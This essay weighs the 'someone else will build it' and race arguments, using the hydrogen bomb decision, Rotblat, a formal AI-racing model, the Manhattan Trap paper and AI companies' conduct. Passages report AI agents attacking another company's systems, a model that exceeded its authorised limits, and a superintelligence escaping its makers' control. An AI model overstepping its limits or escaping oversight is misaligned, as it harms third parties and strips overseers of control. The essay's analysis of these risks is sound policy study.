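The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb is a good test of the futility objection, because the people who predicted that somebody else would build one were right. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses the heat and pressure of an atomic bomb to fuse light ones, mainly deuterium, a cheap and plentiful form of hydrogen. Its designers can make it as powerful as they like by adding more deuterium.

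On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Some American scientists and officials immediately called for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers for an opinion. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse such an effort.

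They objected to the Super because a single one could devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would kill enormous numbers of civilians. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and the same report recommended making atomic bombs available for use on the battlefield and studying how to produce more material for them.

The members disagreed about what to do next. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wrote that nobody should ever produce the weapon and that America should renounce it unconditionally. They wrote that the Soviet Union was by no means certain to build one within ten years. If it did, they argued, the American programme would not have deterred it, and America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with the new weapon.

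The majority had argued that America would be better off without the Super even if the Russians built it, so the forecast that the Russians would build it does not refute their argument. Answering it required showing that atomic bombs were not an adequate deterrent, or that a Soviet monopoly on the Super would do other damage, such as by frightening America's allies.

The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion calling the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted America to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop one. They thought the pledge would need no inspectors, because a country could not get far without a test and America would very probably detect it. Their proposal could work only before somebody had tested a hydrogen bomb.

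The five commissioners were divided as well. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to Truman, three recommended against building the weapon at that time. The other two wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to go ahead provided the military agreed. One of the two, Gordon Dean, feared that a public renunciation could give the Soviet Union a monopoly and would have no good effect on its leaders. Henry Smyth, who opposed going ahead, pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to build at full speed. All five accepted that the Russians could probably develop the bomb about as quickly as America could.

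The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if America did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. On 31 January 1950 he met his three advisers for seven minutes. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, retold the meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982, from an account that was probably second-hand. In Bundy's telling, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said, "we have no choice". In his public statement (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950, Truman Library), he said that the Atomic Energy Commission would continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

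Truman asked what the Russians were able to do, not whether they would do it whatever America did or whether both countries might agree not to. According to Bundy, nobody raised the possibility of a mutual test ban with Truman, and neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. Because the debate was secret, almost nobody outside the government could raise the idea either.

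The United States carried out the first test of a large hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. That spring Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American weapons research during the war, had privately warned officials that the test would destroy the last chance of a ban. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought the plan's momentum was by then irresistible and would not try to change it. Bundy thinks Acheson was almost certainly right about the momentum. If so, it came from what people had done in the two years since Truman's decision.

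### Whether restraint would have worked

Bundy believed the United States may have missed a great opportunity because nobody explored the Fermi and Rabi proposal, though he admitted that Stalin might have rejected it and that any agreement might not have lasted. He did not blame Truman for his choice between the two options in front of him. He thought Oppenheimer and Conant never gave a solid reason to expect the Soviet Union to follow an American example, and that no president could have avoided severe political damage if America had held back alone and the Soviet Union had then seemed to succeed.

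Sakharov, who helped build the Soviet bomb, was much more pessimistic. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes his view that the Soviet side would have seen any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, as a trick or a sign of stupidity. Either way, it would have tried to "immediately take advantage of the enemy's stupidity". He thought American academics had been unfair to Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned hardest for the bomb.

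Sakharov's testimony deserves weight because he knew the people inside the programme and had shared their mood. In his memoirs, quoted in Drell's *Andrei Sakharov and the Nuclear Danger*, he says he had no doubt about "the vital importance of creating a Soviet superweapon". The Soviet effort also began before Truman's decision. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* dates the start of Sakharov's work on the hydrogen bomb to June 1948, when the government asked his teacher Igor Tamm to help study whether one was feasible.

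But Sakharov was a young physicist at the time and did not take part in Stalin's decisions. His remark also concerns what would have happened if America had given up the bomb on its own, as the majority of the committee wanted, so it is weaker evidence about the mutual ban that Fermi and Rabi suggested. To take advantage of a ban on tests, the Soviet Union would have had to test, and America would very probably have noticed. However, the Soviet Union could have prepared during the ban and tested when it was ready.

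The question then is how far behind America would have been. Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who favoured the bomb, later claimed that America would have had no time to catch up. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, compared the tests on both sides and disagreed. In his article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged the committee's advice basically correct. According to Bundy, York added that America's much larger stock of atomic bombs would have given it ample protection.

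Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* reports that the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear bomb on 12 August 1953, nine months after the American test. The bomb yielded about 400 kilotons and used a simpler design that was hard to enlarge. The Soviet Union tested its equivalent of the American design on 22 November 1955, three years after the American test. America had taken two years and nine months from Truman's decision to its own test. As a rough estimate, if it had started only after the Soviet test of August 1953 and taken equally long, it would have finished in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union.

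Even that probably exaggerates the delay. A test ban would have allowed theoretical work to continue, so America would not have started from nothing. And the Soviet Union might have taken longer without American tests to learn from. According to Goncharov, a huge American explosion in March 1954 convinced Soviet scientists that an effective design existed, and they found the key idea within weeks. But American scientists might not have found their own design so quickly without an urgent programme.

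American decisions seem to have affected the Soviet pace in other ways too. Within four days of Truman's announcement, a Soviet committee discussed how to advance the hydrogen bomb, and the government ordered a large programme on 26 February 1950. The work was already under way, so this doesn't prove that Truman caused the order. The Soviet Union would probably have built the bomb without him, but perhaps later. A delay could have mattered, because Stalin died in March 1953 and his successors agreed to a partial test ban ten years later.

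Sakharov's career shows that safety objections can still matter when a technology is expected to arrive anyway. He thought that the Soviet Union had to have the bomb and that America would have been foolish to renounce it. Yet Drell describes him as a passionate opponent of testing it in the atmosphere, because the fallout endangered people's health, especially children's. The 1963 treaty banned atmospheric tests by its signatories, and both superpowers kept their hydrogen bombs.

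### Control over the pace of AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) describes its three proposals. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator can discover that a system is dangerous, but the first proposal alone does not oblige anyone to slow down.

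By then OpenAI had stopped some of its own work. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents attacked another company's systems. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reports that in September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause and said it would resume when it was confident of additional safeguards. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

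These decisions are evidence against the claim that a company has no control over its pace. OpenAI was able to stop training and to keep a finished model from the public. The shelved model is a particularly clear case because it already existed. Someone who had objected to its release would have got what they wanted, and the reply "it will be built anyway" would have been true but irrelevant to their objection.

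A two-week pause is short, though, and a company may make up the time afterwards. It doesn't show whether the company would hold back for two years while a competitor overtook it. It also doesn't show that the whole field slowed down, since the other companies were free to continue. Testing that would require comparing the progress of all the leading companies before and after the pause, and a few weeks are too short for that.

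The pauses are equally poor evidence that lasting restraint is impossible. OpenAI acted alone and could end its pauses when it chose. Under an agreement between companies, or a law that bound all of them, a company that stopped would know that its competitors had to stop too.

President Trump declined to impose anything of the kind. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI* (2026) and a CBS News report from the same days record his position, including the remark that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His position is a reason to expect faster development while he is in office, but it doesn't prove that AI can't be slowed down. Trump was announcing a decision, and people who think it is dangerous can still ask him to change it.

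## Whether it is better to build first than to leave it to someone worse

The race argument is based on the worry that, by stopping work unilaterally, a company may merely give a less careful competitor time to overtake it.

The argument claims that one participant can make a large difference, so even a strict consequentialist might accept it as a reason to start a dangerous project. But it works only if four conditions hold:

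1. A rival really is close, and will finish if we stay out.
2. We really are safer than the rival, or would use the technology better.
3. Our entry does not make the race so much more dangerous that it cancels our advantage.
4. The means we want to use are needed to win.

The last condition is the necessity test again, with winning as the end.

Suppose a lone rival is certain to build a technology and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster with it. If we join the race, we have an even chance of building it first, in which case the risk would be 10%. If nothing else changes, joining lowers the total risk to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%, so we should join.

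But a rival that discovers it has a competitor may start to cut corners. If our own risk stays at 10%, entering helps only while the rival's risk stays below 30%, because at 30% the total is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%, the same as if we had stayed out. We may also hurry. If racing raises our risk to 12% and the rival's to 32%, the total is 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 32% = 22%. Everyone would then be in more danger than if we had stayed out, even though we would still be much safer than the rival.

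If we have only a one in ten chance of winning, entering reduces the total risk only if the rival's risk, which is 20% without us in the race, stays below about 21%. The rival may also be further from finishing than we think. If it has a 40% chance of ever finishing, staying out leaves a risk of 0.4 × 20% = 8%, while entering and winning for certain would raise that to 10%.

### What competition does to precautions

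A new competitor's effect on a race is hard to measure because nobody sees the race that would have happened without it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster.

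For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.6 and then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The more capable team usually wins when µ is large, but a team can easily win by taking risks when µ is small.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

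Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* slightly becomes more likely to win, which raises its expected payoff by *se*/µ per unit of safety given up. It also makes a disaster more likely if it would have won anyway, which lowers that payoff by 1/*n* per unit. The two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety if that number is above 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

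The paper's formulas also cover teams that know more. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the chance of a disaster is:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about the teams' capabilities does harm because teams can use it to judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by dropping its precautions. If every team knows its own and its rivals' capabilities, the leading team takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead, so it takes hardly any when the runner-up is just behind.

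Both findings have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer, because a weak team that took big risks is less likely to win. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. When enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own. It is always at least as safe as either for teams to know no one's capability, including their own.

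The model can't refute the race argument, because all its teams have the same preferences. People who make the argument claim to be more careful by nature than their rivals, and the model leaves out that possibility. But it does show that good intentions may not be enough, since every team in the model would hate to cause a disaster and still ends up taking large risks.

The model also shows a tension between two of the argument's conditions. The worse we think the rival's victory would be, the stronger our reason to enter looks. But in the model, that belief is called enmity, and more enmity means fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams.

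### The Manhattan trap

The same tension is greater between countries. Some Americans want a national project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to develop superintelligence before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the assumptions behind this proposal but argue that those assumptions are reasons not to race.

The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that the first country to have superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, big enough to overcome even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

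If so, China's government would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman think America could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. America might keep the project secret, but this would be difficult because the data centres would be so large. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to be careful. If China can steal the results through espionage, America loses its lead, and if it can't, an attack becomes more tempting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their paper, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

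America might finish the project and then lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but a system that could defeat any army could presumably defeat its makers too. They also argue that the military advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly, because otherwise other countries would keep up or intervene. A sudden improvement would leave the least time to work out how to control the AI.

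Even if America kept control, a few officials or executives would hold enormous power over everyone else in the country. The usual reason for wanting America to win is to protect liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman think a secret, hurried project of this kind would probably undermine it.

They concede that a government might still decide to race. In their example, America gives itself a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which America considers just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival will take the smaller risk and build. But if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the same government should hold back, even though it could not be certain that China was keeping its word.

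A government that cared about everyone might hold back even without an agreement with its rivals, since human extinction is worse than defeat. During the Second World War, when scientists were discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind.

Whether an agreement could last depends on what each country would do if it trusted the other. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do, since racing gets it 1 rather than 0 if its rival races, but only 2 rather than 10 if its rival holds back. This makes the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which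 each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

With these payoffs, a country can hold back without much trust in the other side. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, *p* would have to be more than 1/2. So inspectors who catch most cheats may be good enough if both sides think a race would be terrible.

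A leader who thinks the dangers are small will not accept these payoffs. If the leader values winning alone at 12, racing is better however much the country trusts its rival, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The paper's conclusion therefore depends on persuading leaders that they would not benefit from winning. That may be hard, because people who want to race tend to be confident that their own side can control what it builds.

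Katzke and Futerman also rely on inspectors being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. They think its enormous data centres would reveal it, though they admit this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use less computing power. A harder problem is that the leading AI companies sell general-purpose systems to ordinary customers while trying to make the next ones much more capable, so it isn't obvious where ordinary AI ends and a superintelligence project begins. Still, someone who considers this difficulty fatal has shown only that restraint may fail, and has yet to show that racing is less dangerous. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

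### The physicist who left

The original Manhattan Project began as a race too, and it continued after Germany had dropped out. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in February 1939 that splitting uranium atoms might produce a huge explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to put the idea out of his mind, because he thought scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists would have no such scruples. After Germany invaded Poland that September, he began work on the bomb in Liverpool.

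He never wanted anyone to use the bomb. "We needed the bomb so that it would not be used," he wrote in *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* (Times Higher Education, 1996). If Hitler got one, Britain could threaten to retaliate.

Rotblat moved to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, at the beginning of 1944. He soon saw that the work required an enormous industrial effort even from the United States, whose factories were not being bombed, and concluded that Germany was unlikely to manage it. Though unhappy, he stayed for most of the year in case the Germans had found a shortcut. In March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies.

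Late in 1944 American intelligence officers in Strasbourg found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. An article in The New York Review of Books suggests that Groves passed the news to Rotblat's British superior, James Chadwick, who told Rotblat. Rotblat resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The writer knew of no other scientist who left for this reason.

Rotblat later learned that the German project had effectively collapsed in 1942, before the American one had properly started, so there was no close rival for almost the whole race. The scientists could not have known this in 1939, and their fear was reasonable. But by the time Rotblat reached Los Alamos, he already had good reason to doubt that Germany was a close rival, and he still took most of a year to leave.

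Rotblat's colleagues gave several reasons for staying, which he lists in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article. The most common was curiosity. They had spent years on calculations and wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and they thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but were afraid that leaving would harm their careers. According to Rotblat, these groups were the scientists with a social conscience, and they were a minority. Most scientists were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

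These reasons are all different from the race argument. Curiosity explains why someone would want to see the test, but it doesn't justify building the bomb. Fear for one's career might be an excuse. Saving American lives is a serious moral reason, but it is a new one and requires evidence about how else the war might have ended. A scientist who stayed for that reason was not necessarily wrong, but he could no longer justify his work by the threat of a German bomb.

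Rotblat gave nearly all of this account decades later. Once he decided to leave, security officials forbade him to discuss his reasons with colleagues, so he had to rely on earlier and later conversations. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says only that he left "ostensibly on grounds of conscience".

Rotblat came to think his original reasoning had been poor as well. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), which Miller (2005) quotes, he wrote that a threat to retaliate would not have worked on Hitler, who would probably have ordered the destruction of London from his bunker whatever the consequences for Germany. If that is right, getting the bomb first would not have prevented what Rotblat feared. The race argument holds only if winning stops the loser from doing harm, which is not always the case.

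The project also helped the next rival. Spies gave Soviet scientists the exact dimensions of the Nagasaki bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy four years after Hiroshima. Groves had expected it to need twenty. Rotblat thought the Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without spies, but might have made the sort of mistakes the Germans had made.

Someone who joins a project because of a rival should therefore decide at the start what news would make them leave. By the time it arrives, they will probably have a half-finished experiment, a salary and friends on the project. Rotblat was not sure that even he would behave differently if the situation arose again.

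### Someone other than Google

In a 2015 email, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that someone other than Google should build AI first and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show how he hoped to do better than Google. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, safety would be "a first-class requirement", and the laboratory would support all regulation. He also suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way before releasing a letter about regulation.

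Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In February 2016 he wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. Anyone who follows that rule when deciding whether to join a dangerous race will conclude that a rival is close even when none is, though the rule may be sensible for a car company.

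OpenAI's entry changed the competition at once. On the day it launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". This is weak evidence that OpenAI made AI more dangerous, because bidding for researchers is different from cutting corners on safety. But it does show how quickly a laboratory that had hoped to be neutral began making decisions in response to its rival.

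Anyone who trusts OpenAI less than they trust themselves can make the same argument. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic describes its work as a bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that position to others. Founders who reason this way may be sincere, and even right about the others, but together they increase the number of companies racing to build powerful AI.

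Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in a new version of its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The race argument supports this change. If Anthropic's purpose is to keep less careful companies from winning, stopping while one of them is just behind may defeat that purpose. But the change also weakens the evidence that Anthropic is safer. A company that will pause only when it is well ahead resembles the leading team in Armstrong's model, which takes as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic no longer promises to stop when its competitors are close, which is when the race argument matters most.

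Anthropic could still be safer in other ways, for example if it tests its models more thoroughly or persuades competitors to copy its precautions. It could also pause without having promised to, as OpenAI did for short periods in 2026. Outsiders who want to know whether a company deserves to win should look for precautions that put it at a disadvantage in a close race.

### Books and the race with China

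AI companies also use the race argument to defend particular means, such as their use of copyrighted work. They train their models on enormous amounts of text, including books whose authors never agreed to it. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and authors and companies disagree about whether training qualifies.

In a March submission to the White House's science office, OpenAI (2025) argued that applying fair use to AI was a matter of national security. It predicted that Chinese developers would have unrestricted access to data, and that if American companies did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". It added that a stricter rule would do little to protect authors, since Chinese companies would ignore it. The submission combines the race argument with a replaceability argument, that authors will lose control of their work whatever OpenAI does.

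Besides citing competition with China, OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from books and are trained not to reproduce them, so they create something new without reducing what the originals are worth. *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (Sag, 2025), a law professor's submission to the same office, also argued that precedent already supported fair use, and that the government should be ready to act if courts disagreed. The race has to justify taking something that belongs to other people only if these arguments are wrong, because otherwise the companies may train on books whether or not there is a race.

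In that case, it matters what winning requires. OpenAI compared free access with no access, but companies could also pay. Licences would cost money and take time to negotiate, and perhaps nobody could find the owners of every old book. A government that thought this was too slow could let companies use the books and set the fee they owe authors. A government that needs a farmer's field for an airbase can take it, but is expected to pay. National security might justify overriding an author's refusal, but it is much harder to see why the author should bear the cost.

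In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a suit brought by three authors, the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered some of these means separately. Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann had downloaded a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books in early 2021 and at least five million more copies that June, and the company took another two million in 2022. Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but according to the court's order it preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

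In 2024 Anthropic hired a former Google manager to acquire books by other means. He wrote to publishers about licences but did not pursue the conversations. His team then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

Judge William Alsup ruled that training the models on the authors' books was fair use, because it was "exceedingly transformative". Scanning the books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since it only replaced paper copies with digital ones. But he held that Anthropic had no right to fill a permanent library with pirated copies, even if it later used some of them for training.

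Anthropic argued that the piracy was justified because the copies were at least reasonably necessary for training. The judge was not persuaded, partly because the company had resisted disclosing which copies it had used. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), quotes his finding that not every copy was "even necessary nor used for training LLMs".

Anthropic's later purchases are the best evidence against the claim that piracy was necessary, because they show that it could get millions of books legally. Anthropic might reply that a new company could not have afforded this in 2021 and would have fallen behind. It would then have to show that the time and money it saved through piracy were decisive, but the reason the judge quoted was convenience rather than competition from a rival.

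LegalReader's *Anthropic Ruling Addresses AI, Copyright, and Digital Piracy* (2025) reports that the judge ordered a trial over the pirated library and the resulting damages. Before the trial, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement cost far more than used copies of the same books would have, though it is not an admission of guilt.

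Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) called the ruling a win for an industry that had argued that unlicensed training was both legal and necessary. The Authors Guild called it a mixed decision. Critics can point out that Anthropic valued the authors' books for their good writing, and that Claude can help other people write competing books. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their work, so the judge did not have to decide whether that would be legal. He also ruled only on the law, so an author can accept that training is legal and still think that a company earning over a billion dollars a year should have asked her first.

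How a company treats authors also affects whether it deserves to win. OpenAI told the White House that American AI should prevail because it rests on democratic principles, and complained that China's government treats violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw". If American companies respond by taking whatever Chinese companies would take, they may stay ahead, but they will give up one of the differences that were supposed to make their victory better.
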